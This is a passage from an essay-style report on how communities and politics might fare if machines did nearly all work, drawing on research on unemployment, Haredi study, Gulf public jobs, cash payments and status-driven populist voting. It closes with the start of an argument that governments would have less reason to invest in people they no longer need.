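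Marinescu's *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article* cites the American trial as evidence that more income does not necessarily improve wellbeing in the long run. Marinescu expects governments to find it easier to replace the income from jobs than what jobs contribute to happiness and meaning. Most recipients in both cash trials kept their jobs, so the trials do not test her prediction directly, and they cannot show whether money would keep people active in clubs and community life after their work had gone.

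In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose using the wealth from AI to pay for guaranteed jobs in fields such as mental health support, education and restoring the environment. They fear that a basic income would leave a "meaning vacuum". The Austrian results support their proposal as long as there is useful work for people to do. If machines could do all of it better, a guaranteed job could still provide colleagues, a timetable and a wage, but participants might suspect that the town had invented the work for their sake. Gulf states have some experience of this because they have employed many of their citizens in undemanding public jobs.

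### Living among people who work

Nearly everyone in these studies lived in a society where most working-age adults had jobs and thought others should too. This makes it hard to tell how much of the harm comes from not working and how much from being an exception.

The clearest sign that other people's expectations matter comes from unemployed people who reach retirement age. In a German study, their life satisfaction rose significantly when they stopped counting as unemployed and became pensioners, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found 23% less depression once people passed the age for early retirement. Retirement gave these people a respectable reason for not having a job, without giving them a timetable, colleagues or more money.

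Unemployment also seems to hurt less when it is common. In a British study, people without jobs felt less bad if their partner or many others in their region were also out of work. Across 29 studies, unemployment did more damage in countries where people felt more strongly that everyone should work. In a society where nobody worked, the harm that comes from being jobless while others work might largely disappear, so studies of unemployment would overstate what people would lose.

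Marienthal is a partial exception because almost the whole village was out of work. Jahoda and colleagues suspected that unemployed people elsewhere would fall into despair at a higher income than the villagers had, because they would compare themselves with neighbours who had jobs. Yet shared unemployment did not save the village's clubs or give the men anything to do. The villagers had also grown up expecting to work, and nearby villages still had factories. Shared unemployment doesn't protect people's health in every way either. Chan and colleagues note that job loss raises mortality more where local unemployment is high.

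The evidence could also understate the loss. Unemployed people can hope to be needed again, and retired people are often needed now, by grandchildren or by the charities where they volunteer. Many people regard retirement as a reward for decades of work, so pensioners have a standing they have already earned. People born into a society without work would have no career behind them. They might not miss it, but the contentment of today's pensioners is weak evidence that people who never worked would be equally content.

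## How have communities lived when their members did not have to work?

Most pensioners earned their standing through work before they retired. A few groups have gone for generations without needing to work, or without caring much what jobs they had, and their members had to find respect in other ways. Collier looks at three of these groups and reaches a conclusion that challenges both sides of the dispute. She thinks people can live meaningful lives without work or anything like it, but they need some way of winning the respect of their peers.

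People with jobs can earn status through skill and results, which strangers can recognise too. Collier argues that people without jobs get their status from the family or group they belong to. Whatever one member does then reflects on all the others, so members watch each other's behaviour and are careful about whom they let in. She therefore expects a society that lost work to become clannish and conformist, though she isn't certain that such a future is coming.

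### A court, some charity boards and a poor neighbourhood

Collier's account of life at Versailles relies mainly on the memoirs of the duc de Saint-Simon, a courtier of Louis XIV who spent much of his life in disputes over rank, such as whether magistrates could wear a certain ceremonial hat in front of dukes. The court had Molière's plays and week-long feasts, but Collier says people went to the theatre to see who else was there and to guess at alliances from what they wore. Catherine the Great was far more open-minded than Saint-Simon, yet her memoirs describe much the same gossip and manoeuvring in St Petersburg. The historian Antoine Lilti found that even in the Paris salons, famous as centres of Enlightenment debate, people talked overwhelmingly about politics and each other.

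But courtiers competed for land and well-paid offices, which were scarce and depended on the ruler's favour, so intrigue was how they made their living. They are a poor guide to people whose income is secure whatever anybody thinks of them. Collier also accepts the sociologist Norbert Elias's point that centuries of feudal custom had shaped the court, so it was not the inevitable result of life without work.

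Susan Ostrander's *Women of the Upper Class* (1984) is a better test. Ostrander studied rich women in an unnamed Midwestern city. Only one had a job, and none had grown up expecting to have one. They entertained and made sure their children married suitably, but spent most of their time raising money for the opera, the symphony, hospitals and other charities. About a third disliked the work and did it anyway. Several doubted it achieved much, and one told Ostrander, "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying".

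This remark suggests that effort can keep its point even when people suspect it makes no difference. These women had such suspicions and carried on for years because their friends expected it and respected them for it. The charity work also helped to keep their social circle closed. Many of them did not want the paid managers, or the people the charities served, to have much say. One woman who had married into one of the city's oldest families twenty years earlier still called herself an outsider.

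The third group, working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End, did have jobs. The sociologist Herbert Gans lived among them in 1957 and 1958, shortly before the city demolished the neighbourhood. The men did insecure manual work and gave it little thought. They spent their evenings in one another's flats with siblings, cousins and in-laws, and admired a good talker more than a good worker. They also bullied boys who did too well at school. A family that had moved to a slightly better area told Gans, "People don't visit us here; they think we're rich".

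West Enders had very strong ties to the people they knew, but they had no unions, bowling leagues or parents' associations, and they distrusted anyone who tried to lead them. When the city decided to replace their homes with expensive flats, they repeatedly failed to organise against the plan. On the measures social scientists use, the West End would score high on belonging and mutual help but low on participation and trust in institutions.

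Gans's own explanation does not fit Collier's argument well. He thought the West Enders' suspicion of outsiders was mostly a sensible response to poverty, exploitative bosses and corrupt politicians, and that it was already fading as conditions improved. If he was right, wealth from machines might make such groups more open. Ostrander's women and the courtiers had a different reason to keep people out, because they had privileged positions to defend. All three groups lived in very unequal societies, so comparing them cannot show whether people become clannish because they lack work or because they have privileges or enemies.

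The evidence better supports Collier's view of what ordinary jobs give people. In the late 1930s the American government paid writers to record the life stories of thousands of mostly elderly people. A 2025 analysis found that work was as prominent in these accounts as family and community. People valued a job done well, the skills they had learned and recognition from bosses and colleagues, but few thought of their work as a calling. Jobs do not always bring respect, however. The workers Studs Terkel interviewed in Chicago in the early 1970s, from farm labourers to advertising executives, complained of being treated like robots.

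### Men who study instead of working

Many Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Jewish men in Israel devote their adult lives to intellectual effort that has no practical product, which is much closer to the situation mathematicians may face. They study the Torah and the Talmud, the main texts of Jewish law and commentary, in a yeshiva before marriage and a kollel afterward. They usually work in pairs and argue over each passage. A man can win great respect by mastering what others already know, without discovering anything new.

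Israel's Haredi community has between 1.31 and 1.45 million members, depending on how researchers identify them. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026), which gives the lower figure, describes a way of life based on obedience to rabbis, separation from the rest of society, and the priority of Torah study for men. *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025), which gives the higher figure, reports that the number of men in full-time study rose by 83% in ten years, to about 169,000 in 2023, while the Haredi population grew by about half. Only 54% of Haredi men aged 25 to 66 have a job, compared with 81% of Haredi women.

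By most measures the community is remarkably cohesive. The figures below all come from Cahaner and Malach:

| | Haredi Jews | Other Jews in Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Families in poverty, 2023 | 33% | 14% |
| Households without secure access to food, 2024 | 25% | 19% |
| People who volunteer | 40% | 23% |
| Adults who give money to the community | 89% | 61% |

Fewer Haredi households lack secure access to food than are officially poor, whereas the opposite is true of other Jewish households. This suggests that poor Haredi families get a lot of help from their neighbours, although thrift, cheap community shops and unreported income may explain part of the difference. Haredim also run many interest-free loan funds. According to Regev and Miletzky, the average Haredi household gives away 668 shekels a month, or 3.8% of its net income, compared with 126 shekels, or 0.4%, in other Jewish households.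 However, recent household surveys have included only about 390 Haredi families. About a quarter of each group say they are satisfied with their economic situation, even though Haredim have much less money.

However, most of this help stays within the community. The survey questions about volunteering and giving do not measure whether people trust or help strangers outside it.

### Why men study until they are forty

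In *Subsidized Sacrifice* (1999), the economist Eli Berman tried to explain why fathers of poor families stayed in yeshiva when they could have earned at least twice their stipend by working. He found that 60% of Haredi men aged 25 to 54 in Israel were studying full time in 1996, up from 41% in 1980, and that on average they stopped at about 40. Full-time students were then exempt from military service, which gave them a reason to stay until the exemption became permanent at 41, or at 35 for fathers of five. Yet 46% of men aged 41 to 45 were still studying. Love of learning did not seem to explain it either, because Haredi men abroad, often followers of the same rabbis, usually stopped by 25. In Montreal's Hasidic community, only 6% of men over that age studied full time.

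Berman's answer starts with the help that members give each other. Charities find people jobs, spouses, food and medical care, and the sick always have visitors. Such generosity attracts people who would take the help and give little back. The community can keep them out by demanding a sacrifice that only committed members will make, such as years without a proper wage.

An example with invented numbers shows how the test works. Suppose membership is worth 60 units to anyone who joins. Each year of study sets an opportunist back 10 units, mostly in lost wages, but a committed man only 8, because he cares less about money. If the community expects six years of study, the 60 units an opportunist loses cancel out his gain from joining, while a committed man loses 48 and ends up 12 better off.

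Now suppose the state gives every member benefits worth another 60. Six years of study will no longer keep opportunists out, so the community has to require twelve. The committed man gives up 96 for a membership worth 120, which leaves him 24 better off. The extra years of study have used up 48 of the 60 units the state gave him. Berman concluded that subsidies to such a community mostly lengthen the sacrifice and do little to relieve its poverty.

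Berman's evidence that subsidies increase study is good, but his evidence that study tests a man's commitment is weaker. In 1984 a new party, Shas, began to win public money for Haredim of Middle Eastern and North African origin. By the mid-1990s the share of their men in full-time study had risen from 38% to 54%, while among Haredim of European origin it had risen from 47% to 54%. The same would have happened if men simply studied longer when paid to. The economist Yoram Weiss objected that a community surely knows by the time a man is 40 whether he is committed. Berman replied that older students said nobody had tested them until they left the yeshiva. Rosenberg (2001) argues in *Club Theory and The Ultra-Orthodox Jewish Community* that some of the model's assumptions and predictions do not match how Haredim behave.

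Later events suggest that the law and the money matter at least as much as the test. The share of Haredi men with jobs rose from about a third in 2002 to 52% in 2015, which Cahaner and Malach attribute to economic need and government policy. The rise then stalled, which they think was likely due to higher state support for students. In a 2020 survey that the Jewish Virtual Library cites, 20% to 33% of Haredi men aged 18 to 30 said they would leave yeshiva for a job if the age of exemption changed.

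Leaving the Haredi community is also difficult. Only 16% of Haredi boys take any of the school-leaving exams that universities require, compared with 86% of pupils in state and state-religious schools. In Berman's data, a year of secular schooling raised a man's wages by about 9% and a year of yeshiva by about 2%. Some men may therefore stay because they have few prospects elsewhere, and a community looks more cohesive when its members cannot easily leave.

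Even so, this example supports the hope that people could keep doing mathematics after their work stopped being useful. Large numbers of people have studied difficult texts for decades without expecting a discovery or a practical result, and their neighbours honour them for it. But these students believe that God commands their study and that it protects the Jewish people, so they see themselves as badly needed. Mathematicians who read machine proofs only to understand them would have no such belief to sustain them.

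If Berman is right, machines would also weaken the bonds of such a community. Studying would no longer prove commitment, because no one would be giving up a wage to do it, and the community's help would be worth less to people who could get food and care from a machine. Berman thinks that strict Jewish communities faced a similar threat in the nineteenth century, when Jews gained the right to live and work among their neighbours. Some communities responded with stricter rules on food, dress and contact with outsiders, and many people left. Groups in a society without work might likewise hold together by forbidding more things, perhaps including the use of machines.

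### The price for everyone else

Haredi men can study because other people work and fight. In many families the wife is the main earner, supporting a life of scholarship that gives its highest honours to men. In 1995, families with a father in yeshiva got only 18% of their income from work, almost all of it the wife's. Berman traced at least 70% to stipends, child allowances and other transfers, mostly from the government. *Study: Ultra-Orthodox only pay 4% of total national taxes* (Sokol, 2025) reports that Haredim were 14% of the working-age population in 2023 but produced 4% of tax revenue, and that this would cost the average worker outside the community about 3,540 shekels in extra tax in 2025.

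Military service causes more anger than taxes. Israel's first government exempted about 400 yeshiva students to help revive the scholarship that the Holocaust had nearly destroyed, and a later government removed the limit in 1977. Haredim now make up 23.5% of Israelis eligible for the draft, according to All Israel News, but only 2,560 Haredi men joined the army in 2024. Cahaner and Malach note that most recruits counted as Haredi no longer consider themselves Haredi. Other Israelis have served several tours as reservists since the war began in October 2023. The New Indian Express' *Israel opposition touts progress ousting Netanyahu after U-turn on ultra-Orthodox* (2026) describes widespread resentment of the exemption.

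The High Court has ruled repeatedly since the 1990s on yeshiva students' exemption from the draft. The law behind the exemption lapsed in 2023, and in June 2024 the court ruled that the state had to draft the students. In July this year parliament voted by 58 to 54 to stop the arrest of Haredi men who ignored their call-up. The government warned that arrests could lead to civil war and said the country needed "haredi recruits, not haredi detainees", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Government declines lawyer in haredi draft case, citing known outcome*. In September all nine High Court judges struck down the law against the arrests because parliament had not passed it properly. The Yeshiva World's *Law Freezing Arrests of Chareidi Draft Evaders Struck Down Unanimously* reports that eight of them also found it violated the right to equality.

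Israel's election of October 27 left neither side with a majority. A Haredi party, United Torah Judaism, then planned to offer the opposition leader Gadi Eisenkot its support in return for a law exempting Haredim from the draft, according to Ynet's *Netanyahu ally offers Eisenkot path to PM, demands Haredi draft exemption* (2026). Berman had already described in 1999 how a small, disciplined party willing to join either side can win benefits for its members, which gives them a reason to vote as a bloc. On December 3 the party and Eisenkot's negotiators agreed on a framework for drafting Haredim. The party's rabbis, who had turned down negotiated frameworks twice before, must still approve it, a party source told The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election 2026 Live Updates* (2026).

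Machines could remove much of this quarrel over who supports and defends the country. If nobody had to pay taxes out of wages or risk being killed in a war, other Israelis would have less reason to mind that some men only study. But the two groups would still have little contact. Most Haredim live in their own towns or neighbourhoods and nearly all their children attend separate schools, so they meet other Israelis largely through work, trade and government. In a society without work, there would be less work and trade to bring them together.

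### State jobs in the Gulf

Most citizens of the Gulf oil states have had jobs, but the state often created those jobs for their benefit. In 2001 most of these states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates about 90%. Chan and colleagues report that public employees in Arab countries are happier and more satisfied with their lives than private-sector employees. Young people in the Gulf have often preferred to wait unemployed for a government job.

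This is weak evidence that undemanding work is good for people, because the public jobs also paid better and were safer. It does show that large numbers of people can be content in such jobs, at least where nearly everyone they know has one too. The drawback appeared after oil prices fell in 2014, when governments tried to move citizens into private companies. Many would not work for the wages offered, and some lacked the skills.

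There is much less evidence about trust and participation. Collier has heard that male citizens of the Gulf states may not be expected to have a job, but is still looking for good ethnographic studies of them. Kuwait's diwaniyas suggest that such people need not withdraw into private life. Kuwaiti men spend many evenings in these reception rooms, where relatives, friends and business contacts talk, play cards and argue about politics. Parliamentary candidates have traditionally toured them to ask for votes. The West End had a similar social life but no such link to politics.

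In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work and make up nearly nine-tenths of the population. They build the houses, drive the taxis and look after the children. For most of them, the right to stay has depended on having an employer. Very few can ever become citizens, and existing citizens have a strong reason to keep it that way, since each new citizen would have a claim on the same oil income. A survey of citizens alone could therefore suggest that the nation is contented and cohesive while leaving out most of the people who live there.

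### Payments without conditions

Some communities in the United States pay their members whether they work or not. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in North Carolina in the 1990s and began to share part of the profits among all adult members, according to Brookings' *A story from this American Indian reservation has important lessons*. Researchers happened to have been following a group of local children since 1993, some Cherokee and some not, so they could compare families that received the money with neighbours that did not.

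In *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018) used public voting records and found that the payments made no difference to how often parents voted. But children from families that had been poor before the payments were more likely to vote as adults. A 2010 study by some of the same researchers found that children in the poorest families stayed in education about a year longer, that parents seemed to supervise their children better, and that parents did not work noticeably less.

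The results give some support to the idea that security makes people better able to take part in public life, though mainly if they have it while they are young. The casino also brought jobs and paid for tribal services, which may have helped some of the children. The payments, at first around $4,000 a year for each adult, were too small for a family to live on, so the results show the effects of extra income on people who go on working.

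Such payments also make it matter more who counts as a member. The Eastern Band requires members to prove descent from someone on a roll drawn up in the 1920s. Several other tribes, especially in California, have expelled members since their casinos began to make money, and critics accuse them of doing it to increase the remaining members' shares.

Alaska pays nearly all its residents, including children, an annual dividend from a fund built from oil revenue. In recent years it has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on the share of Alaskans with a job, although more of them worked part time. Another study found that police recorded about 10% more incidents involving alcohol and drugs in the four weeks after the payment, and 8% fewer property crimes. Neither study measured trust, and the dividend is probably too small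 to change it.

Alaska originally planned to pay residents more for each year they had lived there since 1959, so a family that had just arrived would have received very little. In 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled that this discriminated against recent residents. Alaska now pays the same amount to anyone who has lived there for a full calendar year and intends to stay.

### Who did the work?

Apart from the West Enders, who supported themselves, all these groups lived partly on what outsiders produced. Peasants paid for Versailles. Ostrander's women relied on their husbands' salaries and investments, and therefore on the employees whose work helped produce that income. Haredi scholars rely on taxpayers and soldiers as well as their wives, and Gulf citizens rely on migrants. Casino customers pay the Cherokee, and the Alaskan fund earns its money from companies around the world.

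Most of these groups were close-knit, but their bonds rarely extended to outsiders. Living on outsiders' work helps explain why. It gave members a reason to keep newcomers out, since they would have had to share their land, posts or oil money with them. It also gave outsiders a reason to resent the group, as many Israelis now resent the Haredim. If machines did the work and could easily do more of it, members would lose almost nothing by letting someone in, and no outsiders would have to pay taxes or serve in the army on their behalf. None of these groups lived under those conditions, so groups that did might be less closed.

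But Collier's reason for expecting closed groups applies however rich people are. If people are respected for belonging, membership is worth more when fewer people have it. The West Enders kept to people they had known since childhood, though they had hardly anything to share. Ostrander's women had more money than they needed and still treated a neighbour of twenty years as a newcomer.

Public rules can override such preferences, as they did in Alaska, where the court made the state pay newcomers the same dividend as everyone else. But courts can't require longtime residents to socialize with newcomers, and in a society without work the two groups would have fewer places to meet outside their homes.

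## Does losing a useful role turn people against their society?

Workers replaced by machines would have to give up a role that other people valued, unlike the Haredi scholars and the rich women Ostrander studied. Some political scientists think that people who lose standing in this way turn against governments and established parties, even when their income is safe. If they are right, sharing the wealth from machines would not be enough to protect trust in institutions.

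### Losing standing without losing income

In many rich countries, working-class voters have moved towards the populist right, which campaigns against immigration and presents politics as a conflict between a pure people and a corrupt elite. Right-wing populist parties' average share of the vote in European national elections rose from under 2% in 1980 to over 12% by 2016. This shift doesn't fit the economic account of political discontent, in which people who lose jobs or wages want compensation and so should vote for parties that promise redistribution.

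Gidron and Hall (2017), in *The Politics of Social Status*, argue that economic and cultural changes both affect votes partly by changing people's status, meaning how much respect they believe others give them. Working-class men used to take pride in being hard workers. Then secure factory jobs became scarcer, and employers and the media came to value skill and education more than hard work. A party that celebrates the nation offers these men another source of status. People who feel their status is threatened also tend to become more hostile to groups they can blame.

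To test this, Gidron and Hall used surveys that asked people to place themselves on a ten-point social ladder. Across 15 countries, a voter with medium-low status had about an 11% chance of voting for the populist right, compared with 6% for a voter with medium-high status and the same income, education and occupation. People lower on the ladder were also more likely to agree that getting ahead requires corruption. In ten of twelve countries, men without a college education ranked themselves lower relative to the national average in recent surveys than such men did around 1990.

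These are associations, and the cause could run the other way. Supporting populists could make people feel less respected, since populist politicians often tell their supporters that the elite despises them. Nearly nine in ten voters of medium-low status chose a party outside the populist right. Gidron and Hall note that many populist right parties have moved left on economic policy while the centre-left has moved right, so a worker might vote for them partly in the hope of better social protection, and not only out of a wish for respect.

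Equitable Growth's *Populist voters feel a sense of loss that is reshaping democracies* (2025) describes a survey in which populist voters rated their finances, political power and social status now and 25 years ago. Those on the right were more likely to feel they had lost political power, while those on the left felt less respected. Losing respect may therefore make people discontented without pushing them to the right.

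### Workers who keep a shrinking job

In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) followed individual routine workers over time in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. These workers do repetitive tasks that are easy to automate, and they make up 25% to 30% of the workforce in rich democracies. Most of the decline in such work happens without mass dismissals. Many workers keep their jobs until they retire, and employers hire fewer young people to replace them.

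Workers who stayed in these shrinking occupations moved towards conservative and right-wing populist parties, while those who lost their jobs tended to make economic demands instead. In a 2017 conference paper on the same research, Kurer reported that support for these parties faded once people left routine work, whether they ended up better or worse off.

Kurer suggests that traditional welfare policy might do little to stop the populist right. This is plausible for the workers he studied, but most of them still earned wages and had no reason to claim benefits. His results cannot show how people would react if machines replaced them completely and the state paid them well.

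Relative decline can also be financial. *Who is left behind?* links votes for the radical right to falling down the income ranking, which can happen to people who are not getting poorer. A guaranteed income that kept pace with prices but not with the profits of the machines' owners could have the same effect.

### Robots, imports and votes

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from studies of economic shocks that voters did not cause. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied 13 European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each person's vulnerability from the occupations that person would probably have had before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how quickly the country was adopting robots. Since a country's politics might affect how many robots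 its firms buy, they also used the pace of adoption in other countries to isolate the effect of the technology.

In Lombardy in 2006, which was fairly typical, the people most exposed to automation were over 3 percentage points more likely to support a radical-right party than those least exposed. In northern France in 2002, where exposure varied more, the gap was up to 6.5 points. *We Were The Robots* (2019), an earlier version of the research, found that exposed people were also less satisfied with government and democracy and less confident that they could influence politics.

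These results give some support to both accounts. Exposed workers were less likely to have permanent contracts, so money and security probably explain part of the effect. The link with radical-right support held after Anelli and colleagues controlled for whether people felt their status was threatened. But surveys measure that feeling only roughly, so it may explain more of the link than the estimates show.

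Imports have had similar effects in the United States. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010, and American districts that made competing goods lost many factory jobs. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) found that counties more exposed to Chinese imports shifted towards Republican presidential candidates between 2000 and 2016. In elections to Congress, conservative Republicans won more seats in exposed districts, although the party's overall share of the vote hardly changed.

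The reaction also differed by race, so communities that had suffered the same kind of loss moved further apart politically. Exposed majority-white counties became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while exposed majority-minority counties became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost support in both. Autor and colleagues could not determine whether this happened because people were competing for scarce public money or because they identified more strongly with their own group.

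In Austria, factory work declined while employment as a whole grew. Bekhtiar (2025) reports that the share of the population working in manufacturing fell from 16.9% in 1975 to 10.8% in 2020, while the share with any job rose from 56.8% to 66.1%. The far right became a major political force during the same period. A general shortage of jobs cannot explain its success, though other changes, including immigration, may have contributed.

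Colantone, one of the researchers on the robot study, is fairly optimistic about automation. He told Bocconi University that import competition had ruined whole industrial districts, while firms that adopt robots are successful and create wealth that governments can redistribute. Redistribution would help people who had lost income, but it is less clear whether it could help with a loss of respect.

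### How much money would replace a job?

Surveys suggest that people value work for more than its pay. Chan and colleagues cite a recent American poll in which 67% of respondents said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. The most detailed evidence comes from *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. The polling organisation More in Common conducted it in June and July with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works.

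In all four countries, far more people called work important to their identity than unimportant, and 81% of respondents were satisfied with their jobs. Jacobs asked workers how much they valued various benefits of a job and sorted 6,224 of them into four profiles. Intrinsic workers mainly value purpose, learning and contributing to society, while transactional workers mainly value pay and benefits. Of the other two groups, one cares most about belonging and company at work, and the other about recognition from others.

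Jacobs then offered workers a hypothetical guaranteed income in return for leaving their job. The offers rose from 60% to 120% of current pay in steps of ten percentage points, with benefits such as health insurance and pensions unchanged. In a separate question, Jacobs asked workers how they would spend their time if they lost their job and received a basic income, and let them choose several activities.

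| Profile | Share of workers | Would refuse even 120% of pay | Would volunteer or care for family | Would seek paid work or start a business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 33% | 23% | 57% | 46% |
| Transactional | 26% | 14% | 46% | 39% |
| Community | 23% | 17% | 51% | 46% |
| Status-driven | 17% | 17% | 45% | 55% |

The profiles were spread fairly evenly across income groups and between office and manual workers, but their shares varied more between countries. Transactional workers made up 38% of the American sample and 19% of the Danish one, and Denmark has much more generous social protection. People may care more about the other benefits of work once they feel financially secure. If so, those benefits would matter more in a society that machines had made rich, although a comparison of four countries is weak evidence for this.

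Jacobs's method probably exaggerates how many people put something else ahead of pay. Almost a third of the workers he classified rated two or three kinds of benefit equally highly. He put each of them in whichever of the tied groups was rarest, so many people who valued pay as much as purpose or companionship do not count as transactional.

About three-quarters of the workers surveyed across the four countries said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their current pay, and just over half would do so for 80% of it. One in five would not leave even for 120%. India raised that last figure, with 29% refusing, compared with between 16% and 18% in each of the other three countries. India's online sample consisted mostly of university graduates.

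People wanted a fairly modest amount of extra money to give up meaningful work. Intrinsic workers asked for at least 4.6 percentage points more of their salary than transactional workers with similar jobs and backgrounds, or about $2,750 a year on a $60,000 salary. The gap could be larger because Jacobs counted everyone who refused the highest offer as if 120% would have been enough.

These answers seem to conflict with the belief that people need jobs for purpose and dignity, but workers who accept such an offer choose to leave and can look for something they like better. Status-driven workers accepted the lowest offers, and over half of them planned to find other paid work or start a business, which they could not do in a society without work.

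The offer was also hypothetical. Some people who turned down 120% might accept it if the money were real, and some who said they would leave might soon miss their colleagues. The lottery winners who kept their jobs are better evidence of what people do when they can afford to stop working.

### Do people who fear AI think the system is rigged?

Jacobs asked British respondents whether the economic and political system "is rigged to serve the rich and powerful". Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry agreed more strongly. For each standard deviation of extra pessimism about their industry, agreement rose by 0.15 to 0.30 standard deviations, depending on the profile. Expecting AI to replace one's *own* job had no clear connection with seeing the system as rigged.

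The status account predicts that people who value work for more than its pay (non-transactional workers) will react more strongly. On this question, the differences between them and transactional workers were small enough to be chance. Non-transactional workers did react somewhat more strongly on another question, asked in all four countries, about whether AI would harm national politics. But the survey asked people to rate AI's effects on their industry and on politics in the same way, and a generally gloomy person would rate both low.

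The survey shows little sign of a populist revolt either. People who expected AI to harm their industry were no more likely than others to support right-wing or populist parties, and those among them motivated by the work itself or by status were somewhat less likely to. But voting for such a party is not always a protest, since one was already in government in the United States.

These correlations come from a single survey, and they may arise because people who already distrust politics expect the powerful to use AI against them. Only 14% of Britons thought ordinary citizens would benefit from AI's economic effects. A worker who doesn't expect ordinary citizens to benefit could call the system rigged because of who gets the money, without any concern about status.

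Future losses may also fall on different people from past ones. In Jacobs's survey, 40% of white-collar workers thought AI would probably replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. British white-collar workers who expected this were further left on economic policy than those who didn't, but manual workers showed no such pattern. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* cites earlier research in which workers at risk from new technology supported redistribution more strongly, and other research in which they turned to the populist right. Professionals who lose their jobs to AI might therefore campaign for a larger share of its profits.

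### Revolt or withdrawal?

People who lose a useful role may also lose interest in politics, as most of the villagers of Marienthal did. In *Dualization and electoral realignment*, Häusermann (2019) finds a similar pattern in modern Europe. Unemployment and insecure work are most common among service workers, who mostly don't vote. Skilled and routine manufacturing workers, who traditionally had secure jobs, drive the rise of the populist right. Downwardly mobile people are more likely to support far-right parties, but most of those parties' votes come from people who are not downwardly mobile.

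Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties* likewise describes the far right's core supporters as people who feel they have something to lose, not necessarily those at the bottom. Together with Kurer's results, this suggests that revolt and withdrawal could come at different stages. Workers would be most likely to revolt while they still had jobs and could see machines taking over the work around them. Once their jobs were gone, more of them might give up on politics.

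Workers also find it easier to organise than people without jobs, because they meet every day and many have a union or a professional body. Mathematicians founded an association and published declarations within months of losing their monopoly on hard theorems, but they still had departments, mailing lists and salaries. People who had been out of work for ten years would have fewer ways to find each other, although they could organise online or through a church.

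Withdrawal also weakens social cohesion, but governments can overlook it more easily because it causes no disorder. Participation can stay high during a revolt, even as trust collapses. The two can also occur together, since people who feel marginal to society are more likely either not to vote or to vote for the populist right or the radical left.

### Would it hurt less if everyone lost their role?

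Gidron and Hall compare status to a positional good, whose value to one person depends on how much of it others have. Someone who loses a job while the neighbours keep theirs falls in status relative to them. If everyone lost their jobs at once, having no job would not lower anyone's relative status.

Jacobs's model of the guaranteed-income offers helps to show how much difference this could make. The smallest income, *T*, that a person would accept for giving up a job is

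*T* = *M* + (*N*₁ − *N*₀) / *α*.

Here *M* is the person's pay, and *N*₁ and *N*₀ are the benefits other than money that the person gets with and without the job. The number *α* (alpha) measures how much the person values an extra dollar, and it equals 1 if we express all the benefits in dollars. The figures below are invented. Suppose a job pays $50,000 a year and also brings respect worth $6,000 and purpose worth $4,000:

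| Situation without the job | Respect | Purpose | Income needed to make up for losing the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most other people still work | $1,000 | $2,000 | $57,000 |
| Nobody works, but volunteers are still useful | $6,000 | $2,000 | $52,000 |
| Nobody works, and volunteers are no longer useful | $6,000 | $0 | $54,000 |

Sharing the loss removes the disgrace of being jobless, which was the largest part of the harm in this example. It doesn't replace the purpose that came from the job, and the last row shows machines could take away some of the substitutes too. Evidence that unemployed people feel better when they reach retirement age suggests the disgrace is real, though nobody knows how large it is compared with the loss of purpose.

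People also compare themselves with their own past, not only with each other as the example assumes. The populist voters in the 25-year survey shared a feeling of collective decline. *Disappointed Expectations* (Kurer and van Staalduinen, 2022) studies the political effects of the gap between the status people expected as children and the status they reached as adults. A generation that trained for careers would have this gap even if nobody had a career. Their grandchildren might not, because they would grow up with different expectations.

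If machines took over everyone's work, some people would lose more respect than others. A surgeon would lose far more than a cleaner, so the cleaner would move up relative to the surgeon. People who now have the least respected jobs could therefore gain standing, while professionals, who have the most practice in writing to newspapers and lobbying politicians, would lose the most.

Machines are unlikely to replace everyone at once. Chan and colleagues expect that if some people lose their jobs long before others, the belief that adults ought to work will persist and harm those without jobs. A country could spend decades in that position, with millions of people living on payments while their neighbours still went to work. Governments could share the remaining work by shortening everyone's hours as machines improved, as Keynes proposed, so that fewer people had no job. But this would be difficult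 where the remaining jobs needed rare skills, since a hospital cannot divide a surgeon's job among people who have never operated.

People would also find other things to rank each other by. Some would win respect through sport, music or kindness to their neighbours. Others might get it from belonging to a group, as Collier expects. Gidron and Hall's argument suggests that for many of them the group would be the nation.

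## Would those in power still look after people they do not need?

If machines produced nearly everything, people's living standards would depend on whoever owned the machines or could tax them. Governments now have selfish reasons to keep their people healthy, educated and reasonably content, because those people pay the taxes, staff the offices and fight the wars. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that if machines could do all of this, governments and companies would have little reason to invest in people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect much the same result even if nobody in power wants it.

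### The argument step by step

Both works rely on roughly the following argument:

1. States and companies treat people well partly because they need people's work, taxes, knowledge and consent.
2. People can withhold these things, for example by striking, emigrating or refusing orders, which gives them leverage over the powerful.
3. Machines that did nearly all work, including the work of soldiers and officials, would remove the need and most of the leverage.
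4. States and companies compete, so those that spent heavily on people who brought them no return would fall behind.
5. Law, conscience and habit would not be strong enough in the long run to replace the lost need and leverage.
6. People would therefore lose their influence, and perhaps their livelihoods, however much the machines produced.

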